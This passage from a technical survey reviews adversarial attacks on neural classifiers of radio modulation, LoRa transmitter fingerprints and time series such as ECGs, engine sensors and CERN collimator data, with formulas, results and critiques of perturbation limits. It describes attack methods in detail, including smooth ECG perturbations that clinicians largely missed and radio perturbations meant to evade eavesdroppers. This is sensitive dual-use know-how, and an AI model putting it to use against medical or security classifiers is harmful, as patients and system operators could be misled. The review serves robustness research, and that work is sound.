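In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked VT-CNN2, a convolutional network with public code. They used RML2016.10a, a public set of 220,000 simulated signals in 11 modulation schemes. Each signal has 128 I/Q samples, or 256 numbers, and a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) between −20 and 18 dB.

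Their first attack computes a separate perturbation for each signal:

1. Choose a class, compute the gradient of the loss for that class as the target, and scale the gradient to length 1.
2. Move the signal against this gradient, which makes the chosen class more likely. Use bisection to find the shortest step that changes the label.
3. Repeat for every class and keep the shortest step.

If c is the class that needs the shortest step and ε is the length of that step, the perturbation is

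δ = −ε · ∇ₓL(θ, x, c) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, c)‖₂.

This attack uses a single gradient, so it needs little computation, and it also searches for a small perturbation. Bisection is reliable only if the label changes exactly once along the line, which is not guaranteed for a neural network.

Sadeghi and Larsson compared the perturbation's power with that of the noise already in the signal. In decibels, this perturbation-to-noise ratio is the signal-to-noise ratio minus the signal-to-perturbation ratio. When the perturbation was about as strong as the noise, VT-CNN2 misclassified every signal at all three noise levels they plotted. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise's power or less still reduced accuracy considerably.

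Their second attack builds a universal perturbation with principal component analysis, a method for finding the direction that a set of vectors has most in common. The attacker takes N sample signals, computes the gradient of the loss for each, scales every gradient to length 1 and stacks them as the rows of a matrix X. The perturbation points along the unit vector v that maximises

‖Xv‖₂² = (g₁ · v)² + (g₂ · v)² + … + (gₙ · v)²,

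where gᵢ is the scaled gradient for signal i and the sum runs over all N signals. The attacker then multiplies v by the largest length allowed. Because the formula squares each term, v and −v score equally well, although one may raise the loss where the other lowers it. The published algorithm does not choose between them, but an attacker could simply try both.

At an SPR of 10 dB, the universal perturbation halved accuracy. It did far more damage than Gaussian noise of the same power, and more than a perturbation from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm. With 50 sample signals, it took 0.3 seconds to compute, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the older algorithm. It worked almost as well after random shifts in time, and when computed on a different network. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) still uses it as one of the test attacks in a study of defences.

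In all these experiments, Sadeghi and Larsson added δ directly to the receiver's samples in software. Flowers and colleagues call this direct access and point out that a real attacker would need control of the receiver's signal processing. They distinguish it from "self-protect" attacks, in which the sender perturbs its own transmission, and "cover" attacks, in which a separate transmitter sends the perturbation. *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also assumes direct access, setting the attacker's channel to the identity matrix so that the perturbation arrives exactly as sent.

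### What replaces imperceptibility

Human perception cannot set the limit for changes to I/Q samples, and plotting the waveform helps little. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) note in *Dual-Domain Constraints* that noise and interference already alter a received waveform, so its appearance is a poor guide to whether someone has tampered with it.

Sadeghi and Larsson proposed to count a perturbation as nearly imperceptible if its power does not exceed the noise power. This criterion is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for how the power is distributed across frequencies. A weak perturbation at frequencies that the signal does not use can stand out on a spectrum display, and a receiver's filter can remove it. Power is also a poor measure of the harm to communication, because a perturbation that leaves one modulation scheme readable can make another unreadable. Later researchers therefore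 also measured the bandwidth that the perturbation occupies and the bit error rate, which is the share of bits that the intended receiver gets wrong.

### Evasion and bit errors measured together

Flowers and colleagues first tested direct-access attacks, using FGSM on a network similar to VT-CNN2 and the same public signals. At an SPR of 10 dB, the attack reduced accuracy below the 9% expected from random guessing. Gaussian noise needed about six times as much power to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

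They also trained three copies of the network, one each on signals of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, longer inputs gave higher accuracy. Under attack, the order reversed once the SPR fell below 15 dB. This fits the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that attacks grow stronger as inputs get longer, though three input sizes are only a small test of it.

In the self-protect tests, the sender knew the eavesdropper's network and added an FGSM perturbation before transmission. A simulated channel then added noise, and a simulated receiver decoded the bits. The results depended heavily on the modulation scheme. Binary phase shift keying (BPSK) uses two opposite phases and sends one bit at a time. At an SPR of 4 dB, the eavesdropper's accuracy on BPSK fell to about zero, and the intended receiver's error rate did not noticeably increase when the SNR was above 15 dB. At a more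 ordinary SNR of 10 dB, the sender needed about 4 dB more power (2.5 times as much) to keep the original bit error rate. A weaker perturbation, with an SPR of 8 dB, required only 2 dB more power, but an eavesdropper with an SNR of 10 dB still recognized the signal 20% of the time.

Faster schemes were more prone to bit errors. 8PSK sends three bits at a time using eight phases, and 16QAM sends four using a grid of 16 combinations of amplitude and phase. With either scheme, perturbations at an SPR of 8 dB or lower caused bit errors even without noise. At 4 dB, the receiver decoded about 16% of 16QAM bits incorrectly.

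The spacing of the points explains much of this difference. Suppose that the signal has an average power of 1 and the receiver takes one sample per symbol, choosing the nearest point. The two BPSK points lie at +1 and −1, so a perturbation must reach size 1 to cause an error. If it has the same size at every sample, its SPR is then 0 dB. The corresponding figures for other schemes are:

| Scheme | Bits per symbol | Smallest perturbation that causes an error | SPR |
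|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1 | 1.00 | 0 dB |
| QPSK (four phases) | 2 | 0.71 | 3 dB |
| 8PSK | 3 | 0.38 | 8 dB |
| 16QAM | 4 | 0.32 | 10 dB |
| 64QAM | 6 | 0.15 | 16 dB |

These values are only a guide. A real receiver filters several samples per symbol, which removes part of the perturbation, while noise reduces the margin.

Stronger perturbations did not always help evasion. The network misclassified one 16QAM signal at an SPR just below 30 dB, but much stronger perturbations moved the signal back towards the correct class. For 16QAM, the strongest attacks could therefore harm the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper.

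### Senders that hide their own modulation

In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019) developed the self-protect idea into a method for private communication. An eavesdropper that cannot identify the modulation probably cannot decode the message or jam it effectively. The sender computes a PGD perturbation on the clean signal, adds it and rescales the total to stay within its power limit. The intended receiver does not know about the perturbation and relies on ordinary error correction, which in the main experiments uses three transmitted bits for every two bits of message.

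At an SPR of about 11.5 dB and an SNR of 20 dB, the perturbation cut the eavesdropper's average accuracy over eight schemes from 87% to 33%. Random noise of the same power made little difference. The averages conceal large differences between schemes:

| Scheme | Accuracy, unmodified signal | Accuracy, perturbed signal |
|---|---|---|
| 8PSK | 99% | 2% |
| GFSK (smoothed frequency shifts) | 100% | 2% |
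| QPSK | 100% | 7% |
| PAM4 (four amplitudes) | 100% | 10% |
| 16QAM | 48% | 38% |
| 64QAM | 53% | 38% |
| BPSK | 100% | 76% |
| CPFSK (continuous-phase frequency shifts) | 100% | 96% |

QPSK does well on both concealment and bit errors. It had no bit errors in a test with perturbations as strong as 5.5 dB, and it was hard to recognize at 11.5 dB. BPSK tolerates strong perturbations but also seems to require them for concealment. 64QAM gains little concealment and has the most bit errors.

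To improve the trade-off, Hameed and colleagues included bit errors in the objective. The sender maximises the average, over random noise, of

L(f(x + δ + z₂), s) − λ · e(x + δ + z₁).

Here s is the true modulation scheme, z₁ is the noise at the intended receiver, z₂ is the noise at the eavesdropper, and e is the bit error rate, the share of message bits decoded wrongly. The weight λ sets how much errors count. Because e changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, the sender estimates one by adding small random patterns to the signal and decoding it each time. A second version removes the part of each gradient step that would change e.

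At an SNR of 12 dB or more, both versions reduced bit errors without weakening the evasion, although modified 64QAM signals still had many more errors than unmodified ones. Sending two bits for every message bit eliminated the 64QAM errors at an SNR of 16 dB or more, but reduced the data rate by a quarter.

An eavesdropper can also train its classifier to better resist attacks. Hameed and colleagues trained the classifier on signals at 21 noise levels, beginning with the cleanest, and it still recognized more than 60% of signals under an idealized attack that added the perturbation δ directly to the eavesdropper's samples. They used this attack only as a benchmark for those the sender could realistically carry out.

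In *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion* (Wang and Wang, 2026), the sender makes one modulation scheme look like another instead of adding a perturbation. To disguise QPSK as 16QAM, the sender assigns each QPSK symbol to a quadrant of the 16QAM constellation. Each time it sends a symbol, it randomly picks one of the four points in that quadrant to transmit. The intended receiver knows the grouping, so it can recover the symbol from the quadrant.

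The probabilities p₁ to p₄ of the four points in a quadrant control the disguise. Wang and Wang measure its imperfection, in bits, as

2 − H(p), where H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ.

If the sender always uses the same point, the value is 2 and the signal remains plain QPSK. The value is about 0.15 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0 with equal probabilities. The sender minimises this value while keeping the bit error rate within a limit. In simulation, the accuracy of four neural classifiers fell to zero as the SNR rose when the probabilities were equal. The bit error rate was between those of ordinary QPSK and 16QAM, because noise that moves a point within its quadrant causes no bit errors.

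This method requires no knowledge of the eavesdropper's classifier, whereas Hameed and colleagues' sender needs the classifier or a similar one. It also does not exploit a flaw in a neural network. With equal probabilities, the transmitted points are those of 16QAM, so a classifier that labels the wave "16QAM" is correct. Retraining on perturbed signals would not reveal the hidden grouping. However, a single-antenna system needs a modified receiver, while perturbed signals work with an existing one. Wang and Wang also designed versions for several antennas that leave the receiver unchanged.

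### Perturbations confined to the signal's band

Gradient attacks on I/Q samples tend to spread power across the whole recorded band, although the signal may occupy only a small part of it. *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the perturbation inside the signal's band by optimising the perturbation's frequency components instead of its samples. *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2022) uses the same construction.

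For a 128-sample signal from the public set, the attacker gives 31 of the 128 frequency components random values and sets the rest to zero. An inverse Fourier transform turns the components into a waveform, which the attacker clips to the amplitude limit and adds to the signal. The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the 31 components, uses it to adjust them slightly, and repeats. Clipping puts a little power back outside the band.

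With δ added directly to the receiver's samples, 100 steps of the new attack reduced the target network's accuracy to 16%, averaged over all noise levels. PGD under the same amplitude limit reduced it to 20% after 10 steps and 18% after 30, so the new attack lowered accuracy only slightly more and required more computation. However, only 1.7% of its perturbation's energy fell outside the signal's band, compared with at least 22% for FGSM, PGD and a universal perturbation. The new attack also caused fewer bit errors.

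In a separate version for the sender, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to produce one perturbation per modulation scheme in advance. In a simulated channel, about 8% of the perturbation's energy fell outside the band. This version reduced accuracy more than the universal perturbation did, but less than FGSM or PGD, which tailor the perturbation to each signal. All four attacks had small, similar effects on bit errors, because channel noise caused most of the errors.

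Wen and colleagues tested attacks on an eavesdropper that filters the signal before classifying it. They used 1,024-sample signals in 26 modulation schemes, with an SNR of 18 dB and an SPR of 20 dB. Their attack filters the gradient at each PGD step and then keeps only the parts of the perturbation where the classifier is most sensitive. It fooled the classifier on 93% of signals without a filter and 90% with one. FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and a minimum-power attack all succeeded on more than 90% of signals without the filter, but on only 41% to 45% with it.

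The filter reduced the power of those four perturbations, relative to the signal, by only 25% to 31%. That loss seems too small to explain the drop by itself, which suggests the attacks relied heavily on frequencies outside the signal's band. Wen and colleagues' attacker has to guess the eavesdropper's filter, but success stayed near 88% to 90% across four filter types and three bandwidths. The researchers added the perturbations to simulated signals before the filter and left the effect of channel fading on the perturbations to future work.

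### Attacks on transmitter fingerprints

Ma and colleagues attacked fingerprint classifiers trained on real transmissions. They used a receiver two metres away to record ten devices that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard. The classifiers take a spectrogram of the opening part of each packet. All LoRa devices send the same opening part, so differences between the spectrograms come mainly from the hardware.

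At an SPR of 30 dB, PGD reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network from 97.6% to 5.2%. Impersonating a chosen device was harder. The network attributed 21% of packets to that device at 30 dB, 72% at 25 dB and 99% at 5 dB. These SPRs are for the spectrogram, so they can't be compared with values measured on I/Q samples. Ma and colleagues also report success rates of 87.2% for FGSM and 96.2% for PGD at 54 dB. The PGD figure is hard to reconcile with the result at 30 dB, where a perturbation about 250 times as powerful caused slightly fewer errors.

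Another test used a universal perturbation under conditions less favourable to the attacker. The perturbation was computed using another group of devices and a different type of network, and it left the start of each packet unchanged because an attacker needs time to synchronize. At an SPR of 18 dB, it still caused errors on 81.7% of packets, whereas noise of the same power caused almost none. In other tests, which used ten devices, success levelled off at 90% because a strong universal perturbation made every packet look as if it came from the same device, which was correct for one packet in ten.

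Ma and colleagues used packets from real transmissions but added every perturbation directly to the classifier's spectrogram in software. An attacker with a transmitter would need to send a radio wave that produces the same change after the receiver has synchronized, normalized and transformed the signal.

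## Time-series classifiers and what counts as a small change, 2019 to 2026

Researchers have no common standard for what counts as a small change to data from engine sensors, heart monitors and electricity meters. In audio, they can limit a perturbation by what people hear, and in radio, by the bit errors it causes. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019), the first broad study of attacks on time series, used the L-infinity limit from image research.

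### Image attacks on 85 datasets

They used the UCR archive, a public collection of 85 datasets for comparing time-series classifiers. For each dataset they trained a residual network, a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a signal past several layers. Its nine convolutional layers slide short filters along the series and turn it into 128 new series. The network averages each of these over time and computes the class probabilities from the 128 averages.

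Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran FGSM and BIM on the test series, changing each value by at most 0.1. On a series scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an FGSM perturbation of this size has an SPR of 20 dB. FGSM reduced accuracy by an average of 43.2%, and BIM by 56.89%. Both attacks lowered accuracy on every dataset except the smallest, where the network's accuracy was only 30% before the attacks.

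On FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings used to detect faults, FGSM reduced accuracy by 57.9% and BIM by 70.2%. On power readings from kettles, microwaves and toasters, the reductions were 38.4% and 57%. The archive also includes spectra, which run over wavelength rather than time. FGSM cut accuracy from 100% to 50% in distinguishing Arabica coffee from cheaper Robusta. BIM cut it from 80% to 21%, far worse than guessing, in distinguishing Spanish from French ham. Altered series also fooled a second type of convolutional network, whose accuracy fell by 38.2% under FGSM and 42.8% under BIM.

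Half of the archive's simulated datasets were among the six most resistant to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that people designed the classes in simulated datasets to look different from one another, so a change too small to see may not alter the classifier's answer.

The shortest series in the archive, Italian electricity records with 24 readings each, were the second hardest to attack. FGSM changed the label of one example only when the limit reached 0.3. This fits the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, whose square-root rule would give an attacker about 4.6 times as much advantage on an engine recording of 500 readings as on a series of 24. But the two datasets differ in much more than length, so the comparison is weaker evidence than Flowers and colleagues' test on radio signals.

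### Attacks on classifiers without gradients

Many time-series classifiers are not neural networks. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its training series and gives a new series the label of the most similar one. It often measures similarity with dynamic time warping, which stretches the two series to line up their shapes before comparing them. FGSM and BIM cannot attack such a classifier directly because it has no gradient for them to use.

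Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, attacked it through a stand-in:

1. Submit series to the target classifier and record its labels.
2. Train a small convolutional network, the student, to give the same labels.
3. Train a second network, the generator, to alter series so that the student assigns them a chosen class. The generator takes the original series and the student's input gradient for that class.
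4. Submit the altered series to the target and count how many it misclassifies.

For an original series x and an altered series x′, the generator's training minimises

β · (size of x′ − x) + (distance between the student's output on x′ and the desired output).

The desired output puts the chosen class first and keeps the other classes in their original order. A larger β gives smaller perturbations but makes the attack more likely to fail.

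Karim and colleagues also tried a version in which the student learns from class probabilities. A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't produce any, so they took the distance to the nearest training series in each class, negated these distances and applied softmax, which gives the closest class the highest probability.

They found adversarial examples on all 42 datasets they tried, which included machine sensors and heart traces, but success varied widely. The label-only attack on a convolutional network produced 761 adversarial examples on FordB, a set of engine recordings, but only three on another dataset. On the Trace dataset, most of the attacks produced none when the target was class 1, while four versions of the attack produced between 1 and 37 when the target was class 2. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) criticised the method in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series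 Domain via Statistical Features* because it cannot guarantee an adversarial example for every series.

The attack worked best on the convolutional network when it could use that network's own gradients. Karim and colleagues contradict themselves on the label-only attack. They report in one place that it fooled the convolutional network more often than the nearest-neighbour classifier, and in another that it fooled the convolutional network least. Some of their perturbations were large, with a mean squared change of 0.119 on FordB. If the series have a standard deviation of 1, that is an SPR of about 9 dB, and the perturbations had 12 times as much power as those of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues.

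A generator's main advantage is speed, because it does not search afresh for each series. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, removed the remaining gradient computation from Karim and colleagues' attack. Their generator G takes only the series and is trained with

δ = ε · tanh(G(x)),

where tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, and therefore every change within ε. The training adjusts G to make a fixed two-class target network give the wrong label. During an attack, the sign function replaces tanh, so each reading moves by exactly ε. An iterative version applies the generator several times in smaller steps.

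Baronov and colleagues tested three network types on three datasets and measured the share of series whose label changed. Across the nine targets, the average was 48% for FGSM, 80% for a ten-step version of FGSM, 71% for GENADA and 74% for iterative GENADA. The GENADA figures use the best generator for each target. The generators were faster than the ten-step attack but somewhat less successful on average. However, the ten-step attack was not always a strong benchmark. On one recurrent network it missed many errors that other attacks found, changing only 11% of labels, compared with 36% for single-step FGSM and 67% for iterative GENADA.

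The main version of GENADA needs the target model's gradients during training, although Baronov and colleagues describe their setting as black-box. They used perturbation limits of 0.3 to 0.4, which on scaled data means an SPR of only 8 to 10 dB. They acknowledge that the attack can leave visible artefacts.

### Smooth changes to heart traces

An L-infinity limit allows the same maximum change at every time step, but the same change can look less natural at some steps than at others. For example, a kettle draws no power when it is off, but FGSM can lower those zero readings to negative values, which are physically impossible for a kettle.

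Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found a similar problem with heart traces, where PGD left square-edged steps that a heart would not produce. They wanted perturbations that would fool the classifier without a clinician noticing, and tested them on a convolutional network that had won a 2017 competition. The network sorts recordings of 9 to about 60 seconds into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. Its average accuracy on the three rhythm classes was 88%.

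A smoothing filter replaces each value by a weighted average of its neighbours. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, a perturbation that alternates between +1 and −1 disappears, because ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0, while a long run of +1s stays as it is. Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation could therefore remove the part that fools the network. Han and colleagues put the filter inside the attack instead. They wrote the altered trace as

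x′ = x + ⅕ · (K₁ ∗ θ + K₂ ∗ θ + … + K₅ ∗ θ),

where each K is a bell-shaped set of weights, between 5 and 19 samples wide, and ∗ means that the filter slides along the series. PGD then adjusts θ rather than x′. The weights in each filter add up to 1, so the smoothed perturbation never exceeds the limit on θ.

The attack changed the label of 74% of the traces that the network had classified correctly. For atrial fibrillation, Han and colleagues counted only a change to "normal" as a success, an error that could leave a patient at risk of stroke. Two clinicians compared 250 altered traces with the originals and judged that both traces belonged to the same class in an average of 246.5 pairs. When they tried to tell altered traces from originals in another test, they identified 95% of the ordinary PGD examples but only 62% of the smooth ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

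Han and colleagues took one adversarial trace, added random noise to it and smoothed the perturbation again, repeating this 1,000 times. The network misclassified every result. Across the test set, 87.6% of the adversarial examples still fooled the network when varied in this way, which counts against Szegedy and colleagues' idea that such examples are isolated in rare pockets.

The attacker in these tests edits the digital trace after the device has recorded it. Han and colleagues acknowledged that the access this requires would be difficult to get in practice, according to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

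Instead of building a filter into the perturbation, an attacker can put a penalty on roughness and maximise

L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · Σₜ (δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)².

As before, θ is the network's parameters, and λ sets the weight given to smoothness. Over 100 readings, a perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 has a roughness of about 4. A single slow wave with the same power has a roughness of about 0.004, so the penalty strongly favours the wave.

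A smooth perturbation is harder to see in a heart trace than in a kettle's power record, which consists of flat stretches and sudden jumps. Even a gentle wave would be easy to see on a flat stretch.

### Limits on summary statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa raised a more basic objection to norms, which is that in some datasets, series from different classes are closer together than an original and its adversarial example. In a set of chlorine measurements, some series from different classes are within a Euclidean distance of 0.3 of each other, about the average size of the FGSM perturbations tested. In a set of human-movement recordings, the Carlini-Wagner attack caused several changes of 1.5 or more to a single value, whereas many series from different classes differ by less than 1.5 at every point.

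If an attack turns a series into a genuine member of another class, the classifier is right to change its answer. The distances show that this could have happened, but not that it did, because a perturbation can be as large as the distance to the nearest series of another class and still point in a different direction.

Belkhouja and Doppa proposed to limit summary statistics instead. For each chosen statistic Sᵢ, the altered series must satisfy

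|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ.

They used the mean, standard deviation, root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how much rare extreme values contribute to the spread). For a series with several channels, the limit applies to each channel separately.

None of these statistics depends on the order of the readings, so an attacker could shuffle a heart trace into noise without changing any of them. The limit alone therefore does not guarantee that the result resembles the original. Belkhouja and Doppa first considered nine statistics, including autocorrelation, which does depend on order because it compares a series with a delayed copy of itself. They left it out of the final set, which they chose by testing how well the optimiser could keep each statistic close to its original value. Within that set, the root mean square adds little, because its square is the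 square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation.

Their attack does not shuffle readings. It computes

x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²,

with separate coefficients for each time step and channel, and adjusts the coefficients to minimise a Carlini-Wagner loss plus the changes in the statistics. Belkhouja and Doppa argue that this formula reaches adversarial examples that adding a perturbation cannot. For a single series that is wrong, since any altered series x′ is the original plus the perturbation x′ − x. The formula does offer something new in a universal attack, where one set of coefficients changes different series in different ways.

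On two sets of movement recordings, the attack produced the chosen label at least 70% of the time in most tests. On the chlorine data it did about as well as FGSM. When Belkhouja and Doppa retrained networks on the altered series, accuracy on unaltered data rose from 90% to 97% in one case and from 83% to 96% in another. Training on FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner examples lowered accuracy on some datasets. They take this as evidence that norm-limited examples often have the wrong label, but the evidence is indirect, because training on perturbed data can lower accuracy for other reasons.

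### Limits on warping

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, turned to a distance that does take account of order. Dynamic time warping allows one reading to match several neighbouring readings in the other series, as long as the matches never go backwards in time. For series x and z, it fills in a table of costs:

C(i, j) = |xᵢ − zⱼ| + min(C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)).

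Each cell holds the smallest total difference from matching the first i readings of x with the first j readings of z. The last cell holds the warping distance.

Suppose that x is (0, 1, 0, 0) and an attacker moves its spike one step later, giving z = (0, 0, 1, 0). Two readings change by 1, so the Euclidean distance is √2, or 1.41. The table of warping costs is:

| | z₁ = 0 | z₂ = 0 | z₃ = 1 | z₄ = 0 |
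|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The best alignment matches the first zero of x with the first two zeros of z, the spike in x with the spike in z, and the last two zeros of x with the last zero of z. Every match is exact, so the warping distance is 0.

Belkhouja and colleagues proved that a limit on warping distance allows every series that the corresponding limit on Euclidean distance allows, and more. Warping distance is the minimum over all possible alignments of two series. It cannot exceed Euclidean distance, because matching each reading to the one at the same time step is one of those alignments.

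The proof does not show that the additional series keep their labels. That depends on whether timing matters for the class. Han and colleagues note that people classify heart traces partly by the interval between beats. A trace with evenly spaced spikes can have a warping distance of 0 from one with unevenly spaced spikes, even though a cardiologist may be looking for that irregularity.

Computing the best alignment at every step of an attack is slow, and the alignment changes as the series changes. Belkhouja and colleagues instead draw one alignment at random and keep it throughout the attack. The distance along any fixed alignment is at least as large as the warping distance, so if it is below the limit, the warping distance is too. They exclude alignments that match readings very far apart in time, because these produced series that no longer looked like the original.

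To the Carlini-Wagner loss they add

0.5 · (cost along the random alignment) − 0.5 · (cost with no warping).

The minus sign makes the attack favour series that are close to the original after warping but far from it without warping. Each random alignment gives a different result, so one original can yield many adversarial examples. When the attack had full access to the network, it made the network assign every chosen label to every series on all five datasets in the main tests, which included heart and movement recordings.

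Retraining on these examples improved accuracy on unaltered heartbeat recordings from 70% to 75%. The retrained networks also resisted nearly all the FGSM and PGD examples, but Belkhouja and colleagues tested them with examples that had fooled the original network. Attacks computed on the retrained networks would have been a harder test.

### Noise in a particle accelerator

In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) based their limit on input changes on the noise of real instruments. They studied a convolutional network that helps operators align bent crystals in the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. A well-aligned crystal steers stray particles into an absorber, an effect called channelling. Operators rotate the crystal while two monitors record particle losses. When channelling begins, losses usually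 fall near the crystal and rise sharply at the absorber.

The network takes a sliding window of both series and classifies it as channelling, no channelling or a "partial well", a weaker effect that operators do not want. It classified 93.9% of 296 test windows correctly. Fink and colleagues used attack methods to look for the worst noise that could plausibly occur, rather than to study a human attacker.

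That noise has two parts. Fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors together, while the electronics add separate noise to each. For time t and channel c, the perturbation is

δ(t, c) = σ(c) · [0.10 · u(t) + 0.02 · v(t, c)],

where σ(c) is the channel's standard deviation, and u and v lie between −1 and 1. The two channels share u but have separate values of v. The total change can reach 0.12 standard deviations in each channel, but the two changes can never differ by more than 0.04. With an ordinary limit of 0.12, one channel could rise while the other fell, a difference of 0.24. The shared noise therefore makes it much harder to imitate or hide channelling, whose usual sign is that one channel falls as the other rises.

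#### Impossible inputs

Before classification, software scales each channel of each window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds zeros at the start to bring every window to 630 time steps. Attack toolkits normally perturb the network's direct input, here the scaled and padded window, so they can produce inputs that no recording would give.

For example, scaling turns the readings (1, 2, 3) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Scaling always gives a mean of 0, so if an attack raises the last number to 1.32, no set of readings could have produced the altered numbers. Fink and colleagues proved that such impossible inputs exist within any L-infinity limit, however small, around any scaled window whose channels vary. An attack may also change the padding, which does not correspond to any measurement. Spectrograms can similarly be altered so that they match no waveform, and the remedy is similar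 too. Fink and colleagues perturb the raw readings and compute gradients back through the padding and scaling.

When PGD attacked the direct input under a single limit, the toolkit reported a robust accuracy of 9.5%. This rose to 76.7% after Fink and colleagues passed the altered windows through the real processing steps, because most of the apparent failures had come from inputs that broke the rules or no longer fooled the classifier. Robust accuracy under their own attack was 79.4% both before and after this check. Surprisingly, the cruder PGD attack still ended up with the lower figure, probably because the check covered the padding and each channel's total limit, but not the division into shared and separate noise.

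#### Errors that last

Operators look for a trend across many windows, so a single wrong label may not matter. Neighbouring windows overlap almost completely, so an altered reading must have the same value in every window where it appears.

Fink and colleagues computed a single perturbation for windows 190 to 205 of a recording to hide channelling. It changed the classifier's output to "partial well" throughout those windows and left the rest of the trace visually unchanged. An operator could then miss the best alignment and have to repeat the scan. The demonstration used one recording, so it does not show how often such lasting errors would occur.

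#### Fine-tuning

To improve the network, Fink and colleagues continued its training on windows that PGD had perturbed. They then measured robust accuracy at three noise levels:

| Shared and separate noise limits | Original network | After fine-tuning | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 93.9% | 94.3% | 0.4 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 4.7 |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
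| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% | 18.6 |

The largest gain, 18.6 points, came at twice the noise that Fink and colleagues consider a cautious upper bound for the real monitors. At the upper bound, the gain was 6.8 points, or about 20 of the 296 windows. Accuracy without added noise did not fall, perhaps because the original training set was small and the perturbed windows served as extra data. Fink and colleagues conclude that fully automatic alignment remains difficult because PGD still caused errors after fine-tuning.

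### Whether realistic limits weaken attacks

Any perturbation that satisfies the smoothness and shared-noise constraints also satisfies an ordinary L-infinity limit of the same size, so the best attack under these realistic constraints can be no stronger than the best one under the ordinary limit. Fink and colleagues found that, with scaling and padding handled correctly, an attack that could perturb the two channels independently reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 66.9%. Under the two-part noise model, accuracy fell only to 79.4%, so this constraint removed nearly half of the accuracy loss.

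The loss will be smaller where the classifier relies on patterns that an attacker can still change within the limit. Han and colleagues' smooth perturbations were hardly visible to clinicians, yet they fooled the ECG network in 74% of cases.

Warping has the opposite effect, because it gives the attacker more options. A high success rate under a warping limit may mean that the network is fragile, or that the limit allows changes that should alter the label. Statistical limits add some options and remove others. Moving a spike leaves every statistic unchanged but can violate a strict L-infinity limit. Raising all readings by 0.1 satisfies an L-infinity limit of 0.1 but may violate a strict limit on the mean. Comparing success rates under these two kinds of limit is therefore of little use in judging which attack is stronger.

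The choice of limit also affects what a defence achieves, because a network that tolerates small changes in value may still be easy to fool with small changes in timing. Belkhouja and colleagues trained networks on FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples, and their warping attack still fooled those networks in most tests.

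## Attacks sent through a radio channel, 2019 to 2026

Most of the radio attacks described so far added δ in software to samples that a receiver had already recorded. An attacker who has only a transmitter has less control over the perturbation, because distance, reflections and the receiver's electronics change it on its way to the classifier. If a sender perturbs its own signal, x + δ passes through a single channel, which changes both parts alike, but if a separate attacker transmits δ, it passes through a different channel from the one that carries x.

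### What happens between antenna and classifier

A perturbation sent by radio weakens with distance and behind obstacles. If its amplitude drops to a tenth, it loses 20 dB of power. Its phase on arrival depends on the length of its path. At 2.4 GHz, a Wi-Fi frequency, the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so a path about 3 centimetres longer rotates the phase by 90 degrees. Reflections from walls and vehicles arrive slightly later than the direct wave, and the combined signal is stronger at some frequencies and weaker at others.

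The receiver introduces two more errors. It determines when each recording starts, so the perturbation may begin several samples too early or too late. Its oscillator also runs at a slightly different frequency from the attacker's, which makes the phase drift during the recording. A frequency offset of 0.1% of the sampling rate shifts the phase by 46 degrees over 128 samples.

Engineers write an I/Q pair as one complex number, I + iQ, because multiplying by a complex number changes the amplitude and rotates the phase in one step. The received signal is then

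r = Hₜx + Hₐδ + n,

where Hₜ is the sender's channel, Hₐ is the attacker's channel and n is noise. Adding δ in software amounts to leaving Hₐ out.

The simplest channel has one path, which multiplies every sample of δ by the same number, h = a · e^(iφ). Here a is the attenuation and φ is the phase error, the rotation that the attacker failed to allow for. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the signal that would arrive without an attack, with its I and Q parts also written as complex numbers. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by about

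Re(Σⱼ gⱼ* · h · δⱼ),

where Re takes the real part and the star reverses the sign of a number's phase. If the attacker points δ along the gradient and gives it length c, this becomes

a · c · ‖g‖₂ · cos φ.

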